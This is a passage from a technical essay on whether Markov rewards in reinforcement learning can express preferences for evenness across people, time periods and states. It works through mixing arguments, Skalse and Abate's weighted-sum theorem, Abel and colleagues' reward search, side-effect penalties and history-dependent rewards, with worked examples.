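The proof doesn't require a tie between the extremes. If the designer slightly prefers (10, 0) to (0, 10), it still works, because an average cannot exceed the larger of two numbers. It also works if rewards are discounted or depend on the time step, because flipping a fresh coin at each step still earns $(a_t+b_t)/2$ on average, halfway between the extremes' rewards $a_t$ and $b_t$.

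The general test is to look for a policy whose occupancy measure is a mixture of two other policies' measures, but which the preference ranks above both or below both. One such policy rules out every Markov reward for that process.

The argument extends to any preference that strictly obeys the transfer principle, as long as the agent can really trade one person's expected total for another's. Suppose one policy gives Ann and Bob expected totals of $\mu+d$ and $\mu-d$, another gives them $\mu-c$ and $\mu+c$, and nobody else's total differs. Let the agent follow the first policy for the whole run with probability $c/(c+d)$, and the second otherwise. Ann can then expect

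$$\frac{c}{c+d}(\mu+d)+\frac{d}{c+d}(\mu-c)=\mu,$$

and so can Bob. Moving from either original policy to the mixture amounts to a transfer from the better-off person to the worse-off one, so the preference must rank the mixture above both. Its expected return lies between theirs, which is a contradiction. The proof does not use symmetry or any particular index, so it covers the Gini, Atkinson's indices and every other measure that satisfies the principle strictly.

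This version of the proof covers only ex ante evenness. For ex post evenness, the compromise has to spread help within the run, as the fresh coin does.

### Only fixed exchange rates survive

Skalse and Abate prove a more general result. They start with several separate Markov rewards, $R_1,\dots,R_k$. For a problem about evenness, $R_i$ can be the help that person $i$ receives at each step, so that its expected return $J_i$ is the person's expected total. They then consider any ranking of policies that depends only on $J_1,\dots,J_k$. Their Theorem 1 states that if some Markov reward expresses such a ranking, then so does a weighted sum with fixed weights:

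$$R(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^k w_i\,R_i(s,a).$$

The proof uses the geometry of occupancy measures. It starts from a policy that gives every action some chance in every state, and changes it slightly without changing anyone's expected total under $R_1,\dots,R_k$. The ranking depends only on those totals, so the old and new policies must tie, and the single reward $R$ must give them the same expected return. Because this holds for every such change, linear algebra implies that $R$ is a weighted sum of the $R_i$, plus a term that adds the same amount to every policy's expected return.

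For a preference about people's expected totals, this means the designer can choose only a fixed exchange rate between people. If the weights are 2 for Bob and 1 for Ann, a unit for Bob is worth two for Ann, whether he has nothing or has a hundred while she has none.

A corollary of the theorem gives a quick test. If a function $U$ of the expected totals represents the preference, a Markov reward can express that preference only if $U$ is an increasing function of some weighted sum of the totals. A Markov reward can express the preference given by $\sqrt{J_1+J_2}$, because this function ranks policies exactly as $J_1+J_2$ does. None can express the one given by $\sqrt{J_1}+\sqrt{J_2}$ if the agent can trade one person's total against the other's.

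A Markov reward can't express maximin either, unless one person's expected total is never above anyone else's under any policy, in which case a reward for helping that person is enough. Skalse and Abate give this as the only exception, but there is another. If everyone's total rises and falls together, there is none of the conflict between totals that prevents a Markov reward from expressing maximin. Suppose that opening a valve moves Ann's total steadily from 4 to 6 and Bob's from 2 to 10. Bob has the smaller total when the valve is nearly shut, and Ann has it when the valve is fully open. But the smaller total rises throughout, so a reward for opening the valve expresses maximin.

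Guarantees cause the same difficulty. A hospital manager may want to treat as many patients as possible while guaranteeing the poorer district at least 40 appointments a week. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward expresses a goal of this form, apart from trivial cases such as a floor that every policy meets. The same holds for a goal that counts how many people reach a minimum.

They compare Theorem 1 with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, under which a group's utility must also be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a finite set of outcomes and covers every lottery over them. Theorem 1 allows infinitely many runs and uses only the lotteries that some policy can produce, so it does not follow from Harsanyi's.

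A second theorem by Skalse and Abate applies to evenness within runs, which requires a concave function of what happens in each run. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards put all conceivable runs in the same order, including sequences of states that the process cannot produce, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. The square root of Ann's total puts runs in the same order as the total but is not a rescaled and shifted copy of it, so no Markov reward can have it as its return. This restriction no longer applies in a tree-shaped process, where only one path leads to each state, because the state already contains the whole past.

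### A search for the reward by computer

The mixing test can prove that no scalar reward expresses the preference once someone has found the right three policies. Abel and colleagues provide a method that either finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. Their simplest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. If the first action helps Ann and the second helps Bob, the task is to help Ann in one state and Bob in the other.

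Suppose some reward makes both acceptable policies optimal and the other two worse. One acceptable policy helps Ann in the first state and Bob in the second, so those actions must be optimal in those states. The other does the reverse, so the remaining two actions must be optimal too. Every action is then optimal, which makes "always Ann" and "always Bob" optimal as well.

With examples of this kind, Abel and colleagues prove that there are processes and tasks that no Markov reward captures, whether the task is a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of runs. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the result for acceptable policies as a limit that arises in every finite process, which is too strong. In a process with one state and two actions, for example, a Markov reward can make either action best or make them tie, which covers every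 set of acceptable deterministic policies.

The method treats the entries of the reward as unknowns. It computes the occupancy measure $m$ of each relevant policy, after which every requirement is linear. All acceptable policies must have the same value of $R\cdot m$, and this value must exceed that of each unacceptable policy by at least $\varepsilon$. A linear program then makes $\varepsilon$ as large as possible. If the result is positive, the program has found a suitable reward. If not, there is none. For the preference about Ann and Bob, the requirements are

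$$10a=10b,\qquad 5a+5b\ge 10a+\varepsilon,$$

which leave no room for a positive $\varepsilon$.

By the theory of linear inequalities, the search can fail on a finite list of policies only because of a more general version of the conflict that the mixing test detects. When it fails, the policies can be paired so that the first in each pair is at least as good as the second, with at least one strictly better, and the pairs can be weighted so that the mixture of the first policies has the same occupancy measure as the mixture of the second policies.

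The search runs in polynomial time if rewards can take any real value. If the designer allows only a fixed finite set of reward values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

Abel and colleagues also tried the method on small random processes, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different, although the authors warn that such trends may depend on the processes they chose. A preference for evenness makes very different policies acceptable, since giving Ann the morning and Bob the afternoon is as even as the reverse.

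The search requires a full model of the process, and its result may not carry over to another process. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward serving them all. Under maximin, for example, if Ann is always worse off in one hospital and Bob in another, a reward for helping Ann works in the first and a reward for helping Bob works in the second, but neither works in both. A search can also fail because the description of the state lacks something the task needs, as Abel, Dabney and colleagues note in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*.

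### Several rewards with thresholds

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) solves the two-state example with two rewards and a minimum expected return for each. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first action earns (0, 0) and the second earns (1, −1). A policy is acceptable if its expected returns are at least 2 and −8, respectively. If the second action helps Bob, he must receive between 2 and 8 of the 10 discounted units. "Always Ann" gives him 0 and "always Bob" gives him 10, so neither is acceptable, but the two policies that take turns are.

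Miura proves that some number of rewards, each with a required minimum, can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies if and only if no unacceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of acceptable ones. A single reward with one minimum can do this only if no mixture of acceptable policies has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of unacceptable ones. In the Ann and Bob example, if the fresh coin is acceptable and the two extremes are not, several rewards are enough but one is not, because the coin's occupancy measure is exactly midway between those of the extremes. If the extremes are acceptable and the coin is not, no set of rewards with minimums works. Minimums on several rewards therefore suit a taste for evenness better than a taste for concentration.

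The band sorts policies into only two classes, so Bob's receiving 2 units still counts as no worse than his receiving 5. It also applies to expected totals, so a policy that decides the whole run with a single coin toss passes, just as alternation does. Miura adds that the sets of acceptable policies in these examples can be seen as violating independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third one never changes the preference between them.

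### Preferences that pass

Some preferences about distribution fit a Markov reward. A designer may want help for a particular group to count extra, for instance three times as much for patients from a district with a history of long waits. Because this weight is fixed, a reward of 3 per unit of help for that district and 1 per unit for everyone else expresses the preference exactly. But giving a group priority can direct too much help to it. If help for Bob counts triple and the agent has ten units to give, the best policy gives him all ten.

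An ordinary reward can express a preference for evenness within a single step if the state shows how the agent divided that step's help. Suppose the agent divides ten units between Ann and Bob at every step and earns $\sqrt{x_A}+\sqrt{x_B}$, where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are their amounts at that step. A five–five division earns 4.47, nine–one earns 4, and ten–nothing earns 3.16. The reward is nonlinear in the amounts, but expected return is linear in how often the agent makes each division, which is all a Markov reward requires. However, this reward gives the agent no credit for compensating someone at a later step. Giving Ann everything at one step and Bob everything at the next earns 3.16 per step, the same as giving Ann everything at both.

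An ordinary reward can express a generalised Gini function if the ranking of people never changes, because each rank weight then always applies to the same person. Suppose Ann already has 20 units before the agent distributes its ten. Bob cannot catch up, so the two-person Gini always puts a weight of 3/4 on his total and 1/4 on hers. A reward of 0.75 for each unit he receives and 0.25 for each unit she receives expresses the preference, both ex ante and ex post.

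If Ann starts with only 4 units, the same reward still leads the agent to give everything to Bob. He ends up with 10 and she has 4, for a Gini welfare score of 5.5. The agent could have left them with 7 each, for a score of 7. Atkinson's measures pass this test less often than the Gini because their weights depend on the size of the gap as well as on who has less.

### If only the best policy matters

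A defender of Markov rewards may reply that the ranking of inferior policies is irrelevant if training finds the best one. For a smooth concave welfare function $W$ of expected totals, some linear reward does make the best policy optimal. Let $x^*$ be the best attainable list of expected totals, and give each person the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\partial W}{\partial x_i}(x^*).$$

If another policy had a higher weighted sum than $x^*$, mixing in a little of it would raise $W$ above its value at $x^*$. This is impossible because $x^*$ maximizes $W$, so no policy has a higher weighted sum than $x^*$ under these weights.

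Other policies may tie with the preferred one. For Ann and Bob with $W=\sqrt{x_A}+\sqrt{x_B}$, the best totals are (5, 5) and both weights are about 0.224. Because the weights are equal, every policy ties. Adjusting them doesn't help, because "always Ann" becomes the only best policy if Ann's weight is one per cent higher than Bob's, and "always Bob" does if Bob's is higher.

An even policy can be uniquely optimal when it is also the most productive one. If a joint session gives Ann and Bob 0.6 units each per step, a reward that weights them equally favours ten joint sessions, which give totals of (6, 6). But the agent then helps them evenly only because doing so produces the most in total. If a joint session gives them 0.4 each instead, the same reward ranks ten joint sessions below every policy that helps one person at a time.

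A more elaborate reward can break the tie. If the state shows the time, the designer can pay 1 for helping Ann on odd steps and 1 for helping Bob on even steps. Alternation that starts with Ann then earns 10, and nothing else does. The rest of the ranking has little to do with evenness:

| Policy | Expected totals (Ann, Bob) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Alternation, Ann first | (5, 5) | 10 |
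| Ann at every step except 8 and 10 | (8, 2) | 7 |
| Five steps for Ann, then five for Bob | (5, 5) | 6 |
| Always Ann | (10, 0) | 5 |
| Fresh coin | (5, 5) | 5 |
| Alternation, Bob first | (5, 5) | 0 |

A policy that gives Ann eight units outranks one that gives each person five, and the mirror image of the best policy scores lowest. If training stops before it finds the best policy, a higher score may well mean a less even result. The reward is also rigid, because if Bob misses an appointment, the agent gains nothing by making it up to him on one of Ann's steps.

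Above all, the designer has to work out the rota in advance. When that is possible, such a reward can work very well. In a grid-world experiment, Abel and colleagues built a reward from a list of acceptable policies, and Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, quickly found one of them. They had expected this because the list already contained so much knowledge.

### Is reward enough?

Researchers have argued over how much a scalar reward, meaning a single number, can represent. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This claim concerns the abilities an agent develops while pursuing some reward, and a footnote distinguishes it from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is about goals. But they also write that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations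 of objectives", as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a special case that a solution to the general problem would also solve.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that vector rewards are the general case, since a scalar reward is a vector with one entry. They point out that there can be compromises between objectives that no linear weighting favours. They add that any decision affecting several parties involves several objectives, and they count equality as one of the distinct moral aims that people hold.

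Their argument about changing goals applies to evenness. If the designer becomes more averse to inequality, an agent that has learned to predict Ann's and Bob's totals separately can adapt almost at once, while one that has only received a combined score must learn again from new scores.

In the forum post *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (2022), Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley explain that an agent can maximise either the expected score, which corresponds to ex post evenness, or the score of its expected totals, which corresponds to ex ante evenness. If the designer computes the score beforehand and gives the agent only that number, the agent can maximise only the expected score. Even then, the designer may have to withhold a nonlinear score until the end of the run, which slows learning. They also recall that Richard Sutton, a co-author of *Reward is enough*, told them in 2015 that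 "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

One commenter on the post asked what multi-objective learning offers beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into several channels. The question is fair, because a multi-objective agent also turns its list of totals into one number before it chooses. The difference, as Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge, is that the agent does this internally, after receiving the separate rewards.

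Each side is partly right about evenness. A weighted combination of people's totals cannot express a preference for it when the agent can trade one person's total against another's. But Silver and colleagues let what the environment sends to the agent, including the reward, depend on the whole history, so theorems about Markov rewards do not settle their case. A reward that depends on history can express a preference for evenness within each run.

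A preference for even expected totals is different, because no reward can express it, with or without memory. Someone with this preference ranks a single coin toss at the start between "always Ann" and "always Bob" above both options, but any reward gives the toss the average of their two scores. To act on this preference, an agent needs separate totals for Ann and Bob. None of this refutes the main hypothesis of Silver and colleagues, because an agent could develop every ability they list while pursuing a reward that ignores evenness.

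Vamplew and colleagues expect vector rewards to need more computation than scalar rewards, especially as the number of objectives grows. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of stating an objective and find none that is both dominant in what it can express and straightforward to optimise. Their construction for expressing every function of the occupancy measure uses a list of rewards with one entry for each possible transition, but evenness of expected totals among $n$ people needs only $n$ entries.

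## Evenness over time and over states

A Markov reward cannot make each further unit to the same person count for less, because that person's total builds up over many steps. But everything that happens at one moment appears in a single transition, so a Markov reward can express some preferences for evenness over time, though fewer than it may seem.

### A steady flow

A dam controller has 12 units of water to release over four monthly time steps. Suppose releasing $x$ units in a month earns a reward of $\sqrt{x}$. Releasing everything in one month earns 3.46, releasing 6 units in each of two months earns 4.90, and releasing 3 units every month earns 6.93. The steady flow earns the most under any strictly concave reward function, since an extra unit adds more in a dry month than in a wet one.

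The mixing test doesn't rule out this preference. Suppose the controller tosses a coin to decide whether to release everything in January or everything in April. The expected release in each of those months is 6 units, but every run still releases 12 units in one month and none in the other three, so the expected return is still 3.46. The occupancy measure counts releases of 12, 3 and 0 as different transitions, so no mixture of the two extreme plans has the same occupancy as the steady flow.

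This works only if the periods that matter are no longer than a step. If the controller acts daily and farmers care about monthly totals, each total builds up over about thirty steps, so the reward has to depend on the total so far that month.

Discounting also tilts the flow towards the present. With a fixed supply and no losses in storage, the best plan makes the last unit equally valuable in every month. If $f'(x)=x^{-\varepsilon}$, as in Atkinson's family, then $\gamma^t x_t^{-\varepsilon}$ must be the same at every step $t$, so

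$$x_t=x_0\,\gamma^{t/\varepsilon}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the release after ten steps is 12 per cent of the initial one for the square root ($\varepsilon=1/2$) and 59 per cent for $\varepsilon=2$. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 removes this decline when the run has a fixed end. For endless runs, Belomestny and colleagues describe the average reward per step as an alternative to discounting. This average weights all steps equally, but a drought of any finite length doesn't change it.

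People also disagree about whether better outcomes should come earlier or later. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard students about free dinners. Of those who preferred a French restaurant to a Greek one, 80 per cent wanted a single French dinner one month from now rather than two months from now. But when they had to schedule both dinners, 57 per cent put the French one last. No fixed set of weights on the two dates fits both majorities. Money may be different. *Better is worse, worse is better* reports a small classroom survey in which most students wanted the larger of two payments first.

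### Time and risk

A concave reward per step also fixes the agent's attitude to risk. Under the square-root reward, 9 units of water in one month and 1 in the next earn 3 + 1 = 4. If a coin toss instead decides between 9 units in both months and 1 unit in both, the expected return is also 4, the same as from a steady 4 units a month. A farmer with a storage tank might hardly notice the uneven months but dread the toss, which ruins the whole season half the time. Changing the function $f$ doesn't help, because the uneven months and the toss always have the same expected return, $f(9)+f(1)$. Duffie and Epstein (1992) criticise the additive form used in economics for confounding attitudes to risk with attitudes to unevenness over time.

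The best-known way to separate them comes from Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*. It computes the value of a plan backwards from the end. In a form equivalent to the one that Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, use,

$$V_t=\left[x_t^{\,1-\rho}+\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}^{\,1-\theta}\right]\right)^{\frac{1-\rho}{1-\theta}}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\rho}}.$$

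The inner expectation replaces the uncertain future with a sure amount, using $\theta$, the aversion to risk. The outer bracket then combines that amount with the present amount, using $\rho$, the aversion to unevenness over time. If $\theta=\rho$, the formula reduces to an expected sum of step rewards.

With $\rho=1/2$ and no discounting, the sure sequence of 9 and 1 is worth a steady 4 units a month, whatever $\theta$ is. If the coin lands before the first month, the toss is worth a steady 5 units at $\theta=0$, 4 at $\theta=1/2$, and 1.8 at $\theta=2$. The farmer can now be relaxed about uneven months while being very cautious about droughts.

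With this freedom, a plan's value can depend on when the farmer learns the outcome. Suppose the farmer gets 4 units this month, and a fair toss decides whether next month brings 9 or 1. At $\theta=2$ the plan has a value of 13.2 if the farmer learns the result before this month, but only 11.2 if the news comes next month, even though the amounts and their probabilities are the same. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, found that no single utility function on the list of payoffs can represent such preferences. A reward based only on the amounts cannot represent them either, even if it can depend on past amounts.

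It is doubtful that anyone should want an agent to care about the timing of news. Kubler and colleagues cite an estimate that the Epstein–Zin formula, with parameters common in finance, implies that consumers would give up about 30 per cent of their lifetime consumption to learn their fate early, even if they could not act on the knowledge. They also cite an experiment in which roughly 40 per cent of subjects were indifferent to the timing.

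An older alternative avoids this by replacing each month's uncertain amount with a sure equivalent, then adding up a concave function of those equivalents. If the state records the month, this is a nonlinear occupancy objective, because each term is a nonlinear function of that month's probabilities. It separates the two attitudes and is unaffected by the timing of news, but a plan that looks best at the start may not look best later. According to Kubler and colleagues, no standard model can in general combine full separation, indifference to timing and consistent plans, although they find investment problems in which all three hold.

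### Sudden changes and long gaps

Someone may also dislike every change in payoff. *Expectation and Variation in Multi-Period Decisions* (Gilboa, 1989) considers such a person facing four periods, each with a high (H) or low (L) payoff. This person finds HHLL and LLHH equally good and prefers both to HLHL and LHLH, which are also equally good. No sum with one term per period fits these preferences. HHLL and LLHH together contain one high and one low payoff in every period, and so do HLHL and LHLH. Any such sum therefore gives the two pairs the same total, but the preferences require a higher total for the first pair.

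Gilboa's solution adds a term for the change from the previous period:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_t\,u(x_t)+\sum_{t=2}^{n}\delta_t\,\bigl|u(x_t)-u(x_{t-1})\bigr|.$$

A negative $\delta_t$ expresses a dislike of variation. With payoffs $H=3$ and $L=1$, weights of 1, and $\delta_t=-1/2$, HHLL scores 7 and HLHL scores 5. The model limits the size of $\delta_t$ so that a gain in one period never lowers the score, and $-1/2$ is the limit for these weights. If the state includes the previous payoff, the formula is an ordinary Markov reward.

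But a sequence can have few changes without being evenly spread. Loewenstein and Prelec compare two ways to place three good periods among seven: in a block, as periods 3 to 5, or spread out, as periods 2, 4 and 6. The block changes only twice and the spread-out sequence six times, but the good periods in the spread-out sequence are distributed more evenly over the interval. A concave reward per step gives both sequences the same score, and Gilboa's variation-averse formula scores the block higher.

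A survey suggests that many people care about how pleasures are spread over time. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 51 museum visitors to plan Saturday dinners over five weekends. With one French dinner and four meals at home, 88 per cent preferred to have the French dinner on the third weekend rather than the first. When both options also included a lobster dinner on the fifth weekend, only 49 per cent preferred the third. Every plan had dinner at home on the fourth weekend, so the lobster dinner added the same payoff and the same change from the previous weekend to both options. Even a reward that depends on the previous weekend as well as the current one therefore can't explain the shift.

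Their model compares the utility received so far with an even schedule:

$$d_t=\frac{t}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i-\sum_{i=1}^{t}u_i,\qquad \text{Value}=\sum_{t=1}^{n} u_t+\beta\sum_{t=1}^{n} d_t+\sigma\sum_{t=1}^{n}|d_t|.$$

A positive $\beta$ expresses a preference for improvement, and a negative $\sigma$ a preference for even spread. Over the seven periods, the sum of $|d_t|$ is 3.14 for the block sequence and 1.71 for the spread-out one. To compute $d_t$, the agent needs the running total, which it has to remember, and the final total, which it may not know until the run ends.

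### Ten units of harm

How evenly an agent's effects are spread over time does not determine who is affected. Suppose an agent causes ten units of harm, and the designer squares the harm so that large amounts count disproportionately more. The designer can square the harm at each step or each person's total harm.

| How the harm falls | Sum of squares over steps | Sum of squares over people |
|---|---|---|
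| One unit at each of ten steps, always to Ann | 10 | 100 |
| One unit at each of ten steps, each time to a different person | 10 | 10 |
| Ten units in one step, one to each of ten people | 100 | 10 |
| Ten units in one step, all to Ann | 100 | 100 |

A squared penalty at each step gives 10 whether Ann bears all the harm or ten people share it, even if each person's harm is squared separately. Squaring each person's total harm gives 100 if Ann bears it all and 10 if ten people share it.

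This matters for penalties on side effects, which are changes that an agent causes but its stated objective ignores, such as breaking a vase on the shortest path across a room. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier designs. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty at each step for the distance between the current state and a baseline. The baseline can be the initial state or the state that would have resulted from doing nothing, either since the start or in the latest step. One of their distances measures how many states the agent can no longer easily reach. Attainable utility preservation, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Both measure the agent's own abilities, so Ann's losses matter only if they affect what the agent can do.

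A designer could measure harm to people instead, but the baseline would still matter. If the baseline is inaction in the latest step, each new unit of harm is a deviation of 1, and a squared penalty adds up to 10 over ten steps, whoever bears the harm. If the baseline is the initial state, and the state records each person's losses, the designer can square each person's total losses so far at every step. The penalty then adds up to $1+4+9+\dots+100=385$ if Ann bears all the harm, and $1+2+\dots+10=55$ if ten people bear one unit each. This penalty distinguishes the two cases, but it counts harm from the first step ten times and harm from the last step only once.

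Alamdari and colleagues take another route and reward the agent for the prospects of others. In their main set-up, the agent finishes its task before the others act. On reaching a final state $s'$, it receives an extra reward based on the returns they can expect from there. One version uses the worst-off of them:

$$\gamma\,\min_i\;\alpha_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^{(i)}(s')\right],$$

where $V^{(i)}(s')$ is the future return of agent $i$, about which the acting agent may be uncertain, and $\alpha_i$ is a "caring coefficient". This is a Markov reward because it depends only on the final state. It promotes evenness in what others can expect after the agent stops, so harm to Ann along the way counts only if it worsens her prospects. And if a coin toss decides whether the final state is bad for Ann or bad for Bob, the reward gives no credit for their equal chances.

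In a grid-world example, the agent decides where to leave a doll for others to play with. If it is rewarded for the average of their prospects, it leaves the doll near most of them. If it is rewarded for the worst of their prospects, it minimises the doll's distance from the one furthest away. If the reward only discourages making others worse off, the agent leaves the doll where it was.

When everyone acts at once, Alamdari and colleagues multiply the others' rewards by fixed coefficients and add them up at each step. In their experiment, two agents need the same key to make a box.

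| Caring coefficient | Acting agent's reward | Other agent's reward | What the acting agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | Uses the key, then returns it |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other go first |

A little concern for the other agent is very effective, since the acting agent loses only 1 by returning the key and the other avoids losing 90. But with a fixed coefficient on that concern, the two agents cannot share the waiting. However often they repeat the task, the other agent always waits if the coefficient is below 1, and the acting agent always waits if it is above 1.

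The paper acknowledges that an agent rewarded at the end may put off finishing to avoid a bad score. It also notes that different agents' rewards may not be on the same scale, which makes the coefficients hard to choose.

### Even lives and even moments

When both people and moments matter, the designer can lay out the agent's effects in a table with a row for each person and a column for each moment. Here are two ways to divide 20 units between Ann and Bob over two periods.

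| Plan | Period 1 (Ann, Bob) | Period 2 (Ann, Bob) | Totals (Ann, Bob) | Sum of the gaps in each period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | (9, 1) | (1, 9) | (10, 10) | 16 |
| A small lasting gap | (6, 4) | (6, 4) | (12, 8) | 4 |

Taking turns makes people perfectly equal over their whole lives, but the small lasting gap keeps them more equal at each moment. In *Equality and Time*, the philosopher Dennis McKerlie contrasts the two views behind these judgements. On the complete lives view, people should have equal amounts over their whole lives, so great inequality at a given time need not be unjust. On the simultaneous segments view, the sum of the inequalities at each time should be as small as possible, and no one is compensated for having had less in the past. In *Equality of when?*, Galanis and Veneziani add a view that compares people at corresponding stages of life, such as one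 generation's old age with another's.

Critics of the complete lives view find it hard to accept a society in which one group serves another for half a lifetime and the two groups then swap places. Some defenders of lifetime equality reply that such examples seem bad because of features other than the inequality at each moment.

If the same people are present throughout, perfect equality at every moment also gives equal totals, so the two views conflict only over imperfect plans. If someone arrives later, the views disagree even about which plan is perfectly equal. Suppose Ann receives one unit at each of ten steps, then Bob arrives and there are ten more units to distribute. Splitting each unit equally leaves Ann with 15 and Bob with 5, while equal totals require giving Bob all ten. Kumar and Yeoh (2025) suggest in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*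 that letting a newcomer catch up in this way could be unfair to the person who was there first.

The simultaneous segments view suits a Markov reward well. It adds up the inequality at each step, so the designer can subtract the gap between Ann and Bob at every step, without discounting. Because this reward ignores earlier steps, the agent earns no credit for making up for an earlier gap, as the view requires.

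Someone who holds the complete lives view will find the result unfair. In an example from Kumar and Yeoh, one of Alice and Bob gets a cake and the other gets a donut at every step. Alice values the cake at 0.2 and the donut at 0.5, and Bob values them at 0.3 and 0.5. Maximin applied to each step always gives Alice the donut, since the smaller value is then 0.3 instead of 0.2. After 100 steps Alice has 50 and Bob has 30. Giving Alice the donut in 60 of the steps and Bob the donut in the other 40 would leave each of them with 38.

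A designer can also treat every cell of the table as a separate person. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, do this to score an assistant that books restaurants for five friends, though their cells hold each friend's running total at a checkpoint. They note that one could instead combine each person's times before combining people, or the reverse. This choice can change which option scores higher. Adding up the square roots of the four amounts gives 8.90 for the small lasting gap and 8 for taking turns, but adding up the square roots of the two people's totals gives 6.29 for the gap and 6.32 for taking turns.

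### Evenness over places

Places are more like people than like moments, because a robot can return to the same room many times and the visits accumulate. A common measure of how evenly an agent spreads its time is the entropy of its state distribution:

$$H(d)=-\sum_s d(s)\ln d(s).$$

Here $d(s)$ is the share of discounted time the agent spends in state $s$, averaged over runs. Entropy is zero if the agent is always in the same state and greatest if it divides its time equally among all states.

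The second derivative of $H$ with respect to each $d(s)$ is $-1/d(s)$, and the mixed derivatives are zero, so entropy is strictly concave. If two policies have equal entropy but distribute their time differently across states, tossing a coin between them at the start gives higher entropy than either. For example, a robot that always stays in the left room has entropy 0, as does one that always stays in the right room. Choosing between the two with a fair coin toss at the start gives entropy $\ln 2$. By the mixing test, no Markov reward can express a preference for higher entropy.

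There are exceptions. If the robot has only two rooms and must spend at least half its time in the left one, spending more time in the right room always increases entropy, so a reward for being in the right room ranks all policies correctly.

The standard use of this objective is maximum-entropy exploration, in which an agent without any task learns to visit the states of its environment as uniformly as possible. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, study it together with other concave functions of the state distribution. One of their alternatives minimises the divergence from a target distribution $Q$:

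$$\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,Q)=\sum_s d(s)\ln\frac{d(s)}{Q(s)}.$$

This divergence suits a designer who wants a district with three times as many people to receive three times as many visits. The divergence is strictly convex, so the mixing test also rules out a Markov reward for it.

Hazan and colleagues also prove that entropy is not concave in the policy's action probabilities, although it is concave in the state distribution. Averaging two policies' action probabilities at each state can produce a less even state distribution than either policy does. For example, suppose an agent chooses left or right twice, reaching room A after two lefts, room C after two rights, and room B after one of each. One policy goes left first with probability 2/3. After going left, it chooses either direction with equal probability, and after going right, it goes right again. It reaches each room with probability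 1/3, and so does its mirror image. Averaging their action probabilities gives rooms A, B and C probabilities of 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between the two policies averages their state distributions instead, so each room keeps a probability of 1/3.

Entropy measured this way is ex ante. It is as high as possible for a robot that picks one of two rooms at random and then cannot leave, even though the robot sees only one room in each run.

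## Giving the reward a memory: evenness within each run

A robot that picks one of two rooms at random and then stays there explores evenly only on average. For each run to be even, its reward has to depend on where it has been. Likewise, a reward for helping Ann or Bob has to depend on what each has received so far. With such a memory, a reward can express any preference for ex post evenness. The difficulties are how much the agent has to remember and how hard it is to find a good policy.

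### Paying for each change in the score

If the designer scores each run by a welfare function of its totals and ranks policies by their average score, the designer is ranking policies by expected utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences over lotteries (here, probability distributions over runs) have this form.

Their theorem has four axioms. The preference must rank any two lotteries, possibly as equal (completeness). If it ranks one lottery at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, it must rank the first at least as high as the third (transitivity). For any three lotteries ranked in that order, some mixture of the first and third must be exactly as good as the second (continuity). Mixing each of two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not change their order (independence). A preference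 satisfies all four axioms if and only if some function $u$ gives each run a number and the preference ranks lotteries by the expected value of $u$. Ex post evenness starts from such a function, so it satisfies the axioms whichever welfare function the designer chooses.

Bowling and colleagues turn $u$ into a reward by paying the change in the score at each step. If $h_t$ is the history before step $t$ and the run has $T$ steps, then

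$$r_t=u(h_{t+1})-u(h_t),\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t=u(h_T)-u(h_0).$$

The intermediate scores all cancel, and the starting score $u(h_0)$ is the same for every policy, so expected return ranks policies exactly as the preference does.

If the score is the smaller of Ann's and Bob's totals, the agent earns 1 whenever that minimum rises. Over ten steps, alternating earns 5, tossing a fresh coin at each step earns about 3.77 on average, and tossing a single coin at the start earns nothing. If the score is the sum of the square roots of their totals, a person's first unit earns 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32, so each further unit to the same person earns less. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* uses the same construction for rank-weighted welfare and adds everyone's running totals to the state. *AETDICE* (2026) points out that the running totals are unnecessary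 when the score is linear, because each unit then changes the score by the same amount regardless of what came before.

The cancellation is exact only without discounting. At a discount factor of 0.9, alternation earns 3.09 under the smaller-total score. Five steps for Ann followed by five for Bob also end at (5, 5) but earn only 2.42, because the rewards come later. A designer whose learning algorithm discounts can correct for this by dividing the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$.

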